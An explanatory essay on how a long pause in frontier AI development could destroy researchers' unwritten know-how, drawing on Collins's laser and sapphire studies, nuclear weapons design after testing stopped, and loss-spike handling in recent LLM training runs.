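# Loss of researcher talent and tacit knowledge during long pauses in AI development

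## What a long pause could destroy and why it matters for the restart

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt to work on frontier models, the most capable of their day, whether required by law, agreed between states or chosen by the companies that build them. Proposed pauses differ in length. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post from a group that studies the future of AI, considers a worldwide ban of five years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a halt could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and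 Scher (2025) treat a short-term pause and a long-term moratorium as separate problems, and want the halt to continue until the field has good grounds to think progress can resume without catastrophe.

A long pause is one that lasts two years or more. Nobody has tried one, and the stoppages at AI companies in 2026 have been partial. Papers and code would survive a long pause. But researchers would find other work, teams would break up, and they would take with them any knowledge nobody had written down. How much knowledge is lost, and how fast, would directly affect what happens when the pause ends.

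### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what a person can write down for a stranger to use, in papers, code or drawings. Tacit knowledge is what people can do or judge but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Know-how covers both, and codification means turning tacit knowledge into documents, code or recorded procedures. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts that he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

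Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran's nuclear programme. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, yet many of their machines became unbalanced and broke apart. This happened because technicians had assembled the parts without fabric gloves, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers worked this out by trial and error, which destroyed a number of centrifuges and probably took some weeks.

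A rule about gloves fits in one sentence, so it is tacit in a weaker sense than the ability to ride a bicycle. The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge accordingly:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. In a reply to reviewers, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the learner needs to hear.
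- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language or the sense of how to ride in traffic. People pick it up by living among those who have it.

Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. He also warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to learners, who must spend time with someone who has the knowledge in each case. Before a pause, a team could preserve much of its relational knowledge by writing it down, if its members could guess what a stranger would later need to be told, but preserving collective knowledge would require a group to keep practising.

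### An example from training a large model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss gradually falls over weeks of training, but sometimes it jumps, and engineers must decide what the jump means and how to respond. They can carry on, which may damage the model, or return to the last checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at regular intervals) or an earlier one, which throws away computing time. They can also change the settings or conclude that the design itself is at fault.

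Some of this judgement is now in code. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the rule it used for a model with 375 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Every 30 minutes, a program reads the latest 35 minutes of loss values. If the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 in at least one of them, the program restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. Any competent engineer outside the team could copy this rule, but its thresholds suit this run's loss range and need retuning if that range shifts.

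The rule did not cover everything. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Six restarts got as far as step 199,538, and five of them failed there. The failures stopped only when the run went back to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, it resumed from another checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback let it continue. The team had deliberately let the program loop like this, so that repeated failure at one step would alert an engineer. The engineer then decides how far back to go, which the published rule does not specify.

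Experienced people can also disagree about how to interpret a training run. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, published a retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter run whose loss spiked repeatedly. Some outside practitioners told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. The team capped the size of the model's updates and, on a tip from a researcher elsewhere, skipped suspicious ones. Neither measure solved the problem, and after 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer state (the running record that guides each update) and switching to a different optimizer also failed. The spikes disappeared after the team changed the model's design by adding a normalisation step inside its attention mechanism. The team had considered this step at the outset but left it out because an 8-billion-parameter model and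 a trial run at 70 billion had been stable without it.

The tip is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. Whatever let Meta's Llama 3 team train much larger models without the extra step may be too; Marin's researchers suspect that the right settings would make this possible, and they are still looking for those settings. The shared sense of which spikes are tolerable is closer to collective knowledge, and it changes over time. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM team recovered from about 20 spikes by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had triggered them. The K2 Team, in *K2-V2* (2025), left narrow spikes alone and rolled back only for wide ones. Experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) suggest that skipping the data only delays some spikes. A team restarting after a five-year pause with an accurate copy of the old manual might be following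 advice that practitioners were about to drop when the pause began.

Published reports also make the written record look more complete than it is. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which itself tries to codify this knowledge, says that such reports show only what worked and leave out the late-night debugging. K2-Horizon and Marin are unusually open, and neither is a frontier project, so they show what kind of knowledge could be lost but not how much of it the leading companies leave unwritten.

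### Four kinds of loss

A person's skills can fade through disuse, and even skills they remember perfectly can go out of date if hardware and methods have changed. An engineer who spends five years in banking may have both problems.

A team also relies on shared knowledge of how it works, such as who watches the run overnight, whose hunches deserve attention and which alarms need a human. The K2 Team's restart program depends on this knowledge. If nobody knew that an engineer was supposed to step in, the program would keep restarting a doomed run. A team can lose this knowledge when its members scatter, even if they all keep their individual skills.

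The number of researchers who remain also matters. If 50 out of 500 remain, they may together remember everything important but still be able to run only a fraction of the experiments.

AI Impacts argues that if people expect a ban to last more than a few years, students will tend to avoid the field and those already in it will think about leaving. It adds that talent would return more slowly than capital. A lack of new recruits does little visible harm at first, because the experienced staff are still there, but their tacit knowledge is lost if they retire before anyone has learned it. People pass on this knowledge mainly by working together, so those hired after the pause can learn it only if enough experienced staff remain to teach them.

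### Two ways to measure a restart

Reproduction time is the time from the end of a pause until a team can again build the best system that existed before the pause. It can differ widely from recovery time, which is the time from the end of the pause until progress returns to its former pace.

Suppose that a field has 1,000 trained researchers when a pause begins and 200 when it ends. The code, data and training logs have survived, and the 200 rebuild the best old model in six months, which is the reproduction time. If the pace of progress is proportional to the number of trained researchers, and the field can train enough newcomers to grow by 40 per cent a year, it needs ln 5 / ln 1.4, or about 4.8 years, to get back to 1,000 people and the old pace. In that time it makes only as much progress as it would have made in about 2.4 years at the old pace. The numbers are invented, but the gap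 between six months and nearly five years does not depend on any unusual assumption. The reverse can also happen. A field that lost its recipes but kept its people busy on neighbouring problems might make progress at full speed from the first day and still need years to reproduce the old model.

The calculation leaves out compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run models. If chips keep improving during a pause, developers can train far larger models afterwards than before, and progress may be rapid. Progress that becomes quickly available in this way is called overhang. (AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in an older sense, for hardware that is already plentiful when the software for powerful AI arrives.) In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models, one in which developers jump to where they would have been without the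 pause, and another in which they resume at the old rate, so that a five-year pause delays progress by five years. He expects an outcome between the two, partly because a very large training run goes better if the same laboratory did one a tenth of the size the year before. Lost know-how makes a third case possible, in which work resumes below the old rate and the pause delays progress by more than its own length.

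Historical evidence is little help in choosing between these models. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technical progress and found only one case where growth sped up after an outside interruption. That case was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963 and then rose sharply once cars could use jet engines. This is only modest evidence against assuming a rush, because Stein-Perlman doubts that any close historical parallel to AI training exists. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause holds back several inputs at once, including the supply of people entering the field, which is a reason to expect a smaller jump.

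### What the pause forbids

A ban on releasing new models would destroy little know-how, because developers could go on training them in private. A ban on the largest training runs goes further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes such a ban, as does one half of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. That half would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computing work), require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Existing AI would stay in use. Under that half alone, most engineers could continue most of their work.

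They could not practise all of it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text). That puts the large K2-Horizon model at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and Marin's at about 1.2 × 10^24, so the treaty would have prohibited both. A smaller K2-Horizon model, with fewer than 5 billion active parameters, comes to about 6 × 10^23 and would have needed only approval. It had five rollbacks in 1.1 million steps, while the large one needed 29 in its first 210,000. A size limit therefore preserves general skill but removes practice at the scale where training this family of models took the most judgement.

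The other half of the draft restricts research itself. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories could not conduct, assist or share research on more efficient AI chips or on new training methods that greatly raise capability or cut the compute needed. Narrow work such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation would remain legal, so many people would keep using skills close to their old ones. A ban on all AI research, which MIRI does not propose, would end that work too. Teams would dissolve, and universities would have little reason to train successors.

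### Why the speed of a restart matters

People who fear a rush after a pause may welcome the loss of know-how because it would slow the restart. AI Impacts notes that very rapid growth would leave safety researchers less time with each new generation of models and society less time to adjust. The MIRI draft makes loss of capacity an aim when a state wishes to withdraw. The state must give 12 months' notice, during which the other parties may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. A long reproduction time would make those parties more secure.

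Others would see the same loss as harmful, because a slower restart delays whatever good advanced AI would do. The loss may also undermine the purpose of the pause. Barnett and Scher want a halt to gain time for research that could take decades, and that research needs people who understand how these models are built. Safety and capability researchers share much of the same know-how and often work on the same teams, so a pause that scatters one group may well scatter the other.

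All the evidence on the size of these losses is indirect. Sociologists have traced how unwritten skills pass between laboratories, but only where somebody still had the skill. Nuclear weapons designers have worked for decades without test explosions, and some industrial programmes have restarted after a gap, each with its own machinery and reasons for stopping. Economists have estimated how fast organisations forget, mostly from production work. Dismissals and upheavals have broken up scientific communities for reasons unrelated to AI. The AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed, happened when the field was much smaller. Accounts of frontier AI work in 2025 and 2026 are closest in subject, but they describe an industry that is still running.

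## Field studies of how unwritten knowledge passes between laboratories

The best-known evidence that some knowledge passes only through personal contact comes from Harry Collins's fieldwork among scientists. In two studies, he examined physicists' attempts to repeat others' work, with a laser in the early 1970s and with sapphire crystals in the late 1990s. In both, competent groups failed despite having published accounts to work from, and nearly all those that eventually succeeded had first dealt in person with a group that knew how.

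### Copying the TEA laser

Gas lasers produce more power at higher pressure, but the electric current then tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser's axis. It first ran this "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" (TEA) laser in early 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

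Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he identified seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, asking each one for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a citation search found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

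Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded, apart from Origin, had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

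Groups often failed even after a visit and had to call or visit again, partly because the people they were learning from did not know which features mattered. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, since a long one has too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current). People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which does not show how far apart the parts are, naturally put this heavy component on the bench, and their lasers did not work.

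Experts could also be wrong about what was essential. One laboratory handed out equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 on this one component.

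### Measuring the Q of sapphire

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how long it rings after being struck. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q because they add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to match these results, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million.

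Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes only some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Contacts between Russian and Western scientists were weak during and after the Cold War, and some Western physicists doubted the result or suspected that the Russians had special crystals.

Experimenters measure Q by hanging a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, setting it ringing and tracking the decay with a laser. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading, so mistakes tend to make Q look too low. A group that measures a low Q cannot easily tell whether the crystal or its own technique is at fault.

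In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not achieve a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he believed to be good, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week, including about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so special Russian crystals could not explain it. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

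Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that the visits could have passed on:

- Concealed knowledge consists of tricks that experts keep to themselves or that journals have no room for.
- Mismatched salience means that the two sides pay attention to different things, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask. Glasgow had used long suspensions like those in full-scale detectors. Checkhov used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy.
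- Ostensive knowledge is what people have to show or point to, such as the right amount of grease on a thread.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters although the expert does not realise it. A visitor may copy it without either person noticing.
- Uncognised knowledge is like the ability to form sentences in one's native language. Collins thinks it played no part here, since both groups already shared the same broad "language of science".

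Braginsky and two colleagues had already published some of this in a book. They wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they included a diagram with a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and the exact amount of fat cannot be put into words. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that only some of its members had suitable skin.

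The group's leader said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a figure if they got it several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it. Collins therefore suggests that scientists report how hard an experiment was by stating how many months and failed runs came before the first success, and how many runs an experienced person still needs. A team facing a pause could do the same with little effort, and its successors would know how long to keep trying.

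### How researchers infer tacit knowledge

Researchers cannot observe tacit knowledge directly, so they infer it when experts judge well but cannot state the rules behind their judgements, or when competent people cannot repeat a piece of work from its documentation.

A Glasgow experimenter gave an example of the first when he looked at the ring of grease on a crystal and said there was probably not quite enough. He could explain why too little grease was bad, but not how much was enough. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws partly on the recollections of weapons designers, which are evidence of a similar kind.

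Somebody else may be able to find the rule, which weakens this inference. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle, and Collins remarked that a robot with fast reactions might use it although no human could, which makes the skill "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on what the cyclist knows. Both points matter for a pause, because the formula would not help one cyclist teach another, but a machine that used it could preserve the ability to ride even if every cyclist had forgotten how.

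The same paper notes that some builders copied the laser's short leads from working lasers without knowing that the length mattered, so it is unclear whether anybody knew this, even tacitly. If nobody did, the feature could survive the loss of every expert, as long as people faithfully copied a remaining working laser. But faithful copying is hard. Collins mentions a British group that built an apparently exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or explain the failure, and gave up.

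The laser study contains several other possible explanations for failure to replicate from documents, including secrecy. A member of Origin admitted that its articles always contained enough to prove the achievement but never enough for others to repeat it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins found only one British laboratory that helped others freely, a government one so far ahead that it had little to fear from competition.

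Poor documentation is another possible explanation. The early articles were written mainly to establish who had been first. A later one was far more thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors and changed the electrode material as a result. This attempt would have been the best test of good documentation in Collins's study, but after the call the laboratory was no longer relying on the article alone, and Collins published before the outcome was known.

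Effort is harder to judge, because a group that gives up after a month might have succeeded in a year. There is also no comparison group. Telephoning another laboratory was easy, so even a group that could have succeeded alone had good reason to do it. Every successful group had such contact, but this does not prove that contact was necessary. Collins accepts that somebody might reinvent the laser without any help. In the sapphire case, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, and an American group seems to have measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method.

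Both inferences from failure also require agreement on what counts as success. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. There was no such test for early gravitational-wave detectors, because physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. People can tell whether a replication was competent only if they know the right result, which is what they are arguing about. Pinch (2013) sees a tension between this idea and the realism he finds in Collins's account of tacit knowledge, and questions some of the empirical examples. The laser and sapphire cases are less affected by the problem than most, because it is hard to make a wall smoke or a crystal ring for too long by accident.

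Collins has since narrowed his claim. He now thinks much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, which people can make explicit a bit at a time, and that his earlier writings mixed up different types of tacit knowledge. The studies are good evidence that documents usually leave out something important, but much weaker evidence that they can't avoid doing so.

### What happens over time

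Neither study measured how knowledge decays. In both, at least one group was practising the technique throughout, and others learned fairly quickly with its help. Glasgow needed about three weeks of joint work, spread over a year. After a long pause, there might be no such group. The go-betweens who failed to pass on how to build the laser had never built one themselves, so their failure is little evidence about how someone who had built several would do after stopping for five years.

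It may also be hard to tell in advance what a team has lost. Collins writes in *Changing Order* (1985), quoted on the course page *Collins*, that scientists did not know whether they had the expertise to build the laser until they tried. A team could answer every interview question about its old work correctly and discover the gaps only when it restarted.

Techniques often become easier with time. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, often needed someone trained by the inventor's group at Berkeley, but companies can now buy sophisticated accelerators for industrial use. Even in the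 early 1970s, a British laboratory that had failed to build a TEA laser bought one from a Canadian firm.

Collins describes four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. Contact between researchers makes the unmentioned details obvious, better science reveals why certain habits matter, more people learn the skill while it is still tacit, or somebody builds the procedure into a machine. All four depend on people continuing to work. A pause would probably leave each technique at the stage it had reached, which would put those that still relied on exceptional personal skill at risk, while those already built into products would survive well.

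### How far AI work resembles these laboratories

The clearest difference is that software can be copied exactly. A copy of a training program includes every important setting, even if nobody has noticed that it matters, so the problem of the short leads need not arise. This advantage lasts only while the program runs on the same kind of hardware with the same supporting software. A team adapting old code to new chips after five years would have to decide which details to keep, and might guess wrong as the laser builders did.

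Running many quick trials may not reveal why results are poor. The Glasgow group tried 20 suspensions in three weeks, but poor technique and a poor crystal both lower the reading, so the group could not tell that its crystal was worse than Checkhov had said until he checked his notebooks. AI researchers can also run many small experiments quickly, but a problem may appear only in the full run, as Marin's loss spikes did. When a full run takes weeks and a great deal of computing time, researchers can make far fewer attempts than the Glasgow group could.

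A restarting AI team would have less reason for doubt than the Western sapphire groups had. It could run the old model, if a copy survived, and compare its new training curves with the old logs. People give up sooner when they doubt that something is possible. One physicist told Collins that starting a helium–neon laser took so much patience that people wouldn't believe it could work unless they already knew it did.

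In other respects, knowledge of frontier AI looks harder to pass on. One experienced person could rebuild a TEA laser, which was a small device, but a frontier model needs many specialists, and a single visitor like Checkhov could carry only part of what they know. AI companies also compete, as the British laboratories did, and have similar reasons to withhold information. A treaty like MIRI's draft could add a legal barrier, because its ban on sharing research into more powerful training methods might rule out some visits and joint work of the kind that taught Glasgow to measure sapphire.

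## Nuclear weapons design after testing stopped

When the United States stopped test explosions in 1992, its nuclear weapons designers kept their jobs, laboratories, computers and records. But they could no longer do the final check on a new design, which was to explode it and see whether it behaved as predicted. By contrast, a physicist who failed to copy the TEA laser could telephone somebody whose laser worked. A cap on large training runs would put AI researchers in a similar position to the weapons designers.

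Three years later MacKenzie and Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that if design stopped for long enough, the world would in a limited sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons. So much tacit knowledge would be lost that anyone who wanted the technology back would have to reinvent part of it rather than just copy it. MacKenzie reprinted their article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

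The two were arguing against a common view. A group of American defence scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept the comparison for explicit knowledge, since half a century of publication has put much of the relevant science in the public domain for good. Their case concerns the rest, and it has three premises:

1. Designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement that nobody has managed to write down in full. Designers learn it over many years by comparing their predictions with test results, and they pass it on by working alongside younger colleagues.
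2. States that built the bomb later could not just follow instructions. They needed people who had worked on an earlier bomb, or years of their own trial and error, or both.
3. Skills that nobody practises decay, and they die out if the people who have them retire without successors.

If all this is right, nobody would be able to use the surviving drawings properly after a long enough break in design and production (the article suggests two generations). People could build the weapons again, but it might be as hard as the first time. It might also be impossible to tell whether they had recovered the old skill or developed a new one. Archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools have the same problem, because they cannot know how closely their technique matches that of the original toolmakers.

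### Judgement learned from tests

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The interviewers had no security clearance and asked about how people worked rather than the internal design of the weapons.

Designers relied heavily on computer programs called codes, typically between 100,000 and a million lines long. The underlying physics was well established, but nobody could calculate from it exactly what a particular weapon would do. Every code therefore contained approximations, and choosing them took experience. One interviewee thought that the codes accounted for 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only half. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The laboratories would not use a new code until it reproduced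 the results of earlier tests. Even then, they considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it.

Designers filled the remaining gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and whether a change in materials or temperature would matter. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but could not, because, he said, "It's too dynamic." A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Interviewees estimated that the United States had 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about 80 around 1976.

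Much of this judgement was collective. Senior designers reviewed every proposal, and one designer told an anthropologist that perhaps one idea in twenty was ever tested. Parts often picked up small nicks and scratches during assembly, and throwing away every damaged part would have cost too much, so the factories relied on designers at the laboratories to review reports of the flaws and decide which ones mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore, the second of the two American design laboratories, handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

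Many of these witnesses had a stake in saying that only tests can teach judgement, because they opposed a ban on testing. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban agreed about the importance of judgement, as did the computing specialists, who might have gained from claiming that their codes were enough. This is a fair answer to the charge of lobbying, but a weaker one to the suspicion that people in any skilled trade tend to think outsiders could not learn it from a book.

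A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, designed close to the point where small changes could make them fail. Simpler and heavier designs tolerate more error, so rebuilding an early weapon might take much less judgement than improving on the latest one. The same may be true of AI models. A team that reproduces a five-year-old model on much better hardware can be less efficient than the original builders had to be, so it may need less skill, though it would still need the full skill to go beyond that model.

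### How later programmes got the bomb

The physicists who built the first bomb expected designing it to be easy. The two sociologists recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. In less than three years the laboratory's technical staff had grown to about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

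Later programmes already knew that a bomb was possible, and some knew much more. If written knowledge were enough, they should have been much quicker. The dates in the table are from MacKenzie, and the intervals are the differences between them.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Veterans of an earlier design programme | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
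| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | 3 |

The Soviet bomb project comes closest to testing whether a team can build a bomb from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team, none of whom had worked at Los Alamos, decided to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The documents did save some effort, because the team could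 concentrate on one approach, whereas the Americans had pursued several.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. When an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but they often did not know how to make them, because each had seen only part of the project. In 1944 planners had expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British had also meant to copy the American bomb exactly, but they ended up changing the design.

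Of these cases, Britain's looks most like that of an AI company restarting after a pause with some of its old staff and records. Britain's progress was slow partly because other government organisations had different priorities and resisted releasing skilled people to the bomb project. After a long AI pause, researchers' new employers might be just as reluctant to let them go.

More recent programmes seem to fit the pattern, although the evidence is thinner. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq began a programme around the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought a good deal of modern equipment abroad, but it had no bomb when war came in 1991. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its best means of getting the necessary material, but inspectors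 also found that it lacked skilled people.

Not all the evidence supports the sociologists. As far as anyone knows, every country after the United States succeeded with its first test, and the Soviet Union, France and China did so without teachers. MacKenzie concedes that this counts against a strong version of the argument. The time each programme took is also hard to interpret. Each had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which usually took far more money and labour than the design work, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Countries also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb and how much they could spend. The move from atomic to hydrogen bombs, which required less of this industrial preparation, took three of the four followers less time than it had taken the Americans. MacKenzie infers that tacit knowledge may matter less for that step.

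The Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, and its staff could consult everything Los Alamos had recorded. Its first two tests failed, and its first hydrogen bomb released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The government began to trust its designs only in about 1956. These failures suggest that a new team with complete records and ample money can still need several years to become reliable at original work. They are weak evidence of how well people can copy from records, because Livermore deliberately tried new ideas instead of copying Los Alamos.

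### What newcomers can do on paper

The Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project, directly challenged the first premise. Livermore recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the stated aim, which was to see whether a few capable physicists could produce "a credible weapon design" using only unclassified technology. The organisers wanted to know whether a small country could do the same. The three produced a design, so able newcomers could evidently work out the essential ideas behind a basic weapon without any contact with experienced designers.

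The experiment's success is evidence against the idea that design knowledge is mostly tacit, but it produced only a design on paper. The Soviet and British programmes had most of their trouble after they already had a good design, and spent years learning how to make, check and assemble the parts. The experiment also relied on experienced people to judge whether the result was credible. Those best placed to do so had designed weapons that worked, and a country whose designers had all died would have no such people. The standard was also modest, since the weapon only had to give a small nation some influence abroad, while the interviewees had much more refined designs in mind.

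Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, went further than the experiment, arguing in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could make a crude but workable bomb with ordinary equipment and published knowledge. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which concluded that a terrorist group could succeed but would need people with practical experience in several fields. Nobody is known to have tried, so the question remains open.

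Three bright graduates could probably also write a respectable plan for training a large language model from the papers already published, but they would still have to make it work in a full training run like Marin's.

### Keeping designers at work without tests

The American government tried to prevent the loss of practice that the third premise assumes. Its Stockpile Stewardship programme had the laboratories keep existing weapons safe and reliable without exploding any, using computer simulation, smaller experiments and regular inspection. Los Alamos National Laboratory described this as the top priority of its weapons programme, and noted that the country had built no new nuclear weapon since 1989. The programme also gave the designers a reason to stay and something to teach their successors. It is one of the largest and most expensive attempts to maintain a cadre, a group that keeps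 working during a gap so that it can pass on its skills.

The designers were worried at first. In 1993, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former members to discuss its future. One said there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own. A participant also proposed that, if testing were impossible, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. According to MacKenzie, the record of the discussion contains no objection.

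The laboratories kept their weapons expertise, but the work changed. Gusterson (2005) describes how the scientists who stayed moved into simulated testing and tried to train a new generation to look after weapons it could not test. Even a small change, such as replacing one glue with another in an ageing weapon, could frighten a design team unsure whether the weapon would still work. Other problems became harder, such as devising laboratory experiments to learn about an ageing weapon, or using modern physics to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

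The stewards learned things their predecessors had never needed to know, about how weapons age and what the old measurements meant, while losing touch with the tests that had shaped the older designers' judgement. This is a problem for the idea of uninvention, which treats a skill as something people either pass on or lose. The knowledge was also spread among many specialists. Machinists, materials scientists and programmers could continue much of their work after 1992, but the people who prepared and ran test explosions could not.

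Reports from Los Alamos more than thirty years after testing stopped suggest that the losses were uneven in this way. Gibson (2026), in *Transforming learning*, interviewed Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who once directed nuclear tests. He said that in his day knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". He and his colleagues had been too busy testing to write it down. The laboratory is now designing the W93, a submarine warhead that it counts as the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. One engineer on the team came from the Navy with some nuclear background but no experience of weapons design. The article appeared in the laboratory's own magazine, and the laboratory has an interest in presenting its training well, so Cosimi's admission is stronger evidence than the praise for new courses. Nobody can say how well the newcomers have learned to design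 until the W93 is finished.

The laboratory now puts a lot of effort into passing on the knowledge that remains. About 10 to 15 employees at a time take a three-year internal course in weapons science, which takes up to 20 hours a week. Over eight years, a team has recorded more than 100 videos of experts explaining their work and decisions, many of them shortly before retirement. The W93 team is writing down the reasons for its choices so that the designers of the next weapon can use them.

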